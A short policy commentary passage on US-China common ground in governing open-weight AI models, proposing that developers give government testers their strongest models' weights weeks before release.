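While developers in both the United States and China publish weights, no country acting alone can do much about the most capable models. The two governments have some common ground. Beijing's draft treats AI-generated malicious code as too dangerous to export, and CCTV News (央视新闻) quotes the ministry as favouring international talks on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. A modest first agreement could require developers in both countries to give government testers the weights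 of their strongest models a few weeks before publishing them.
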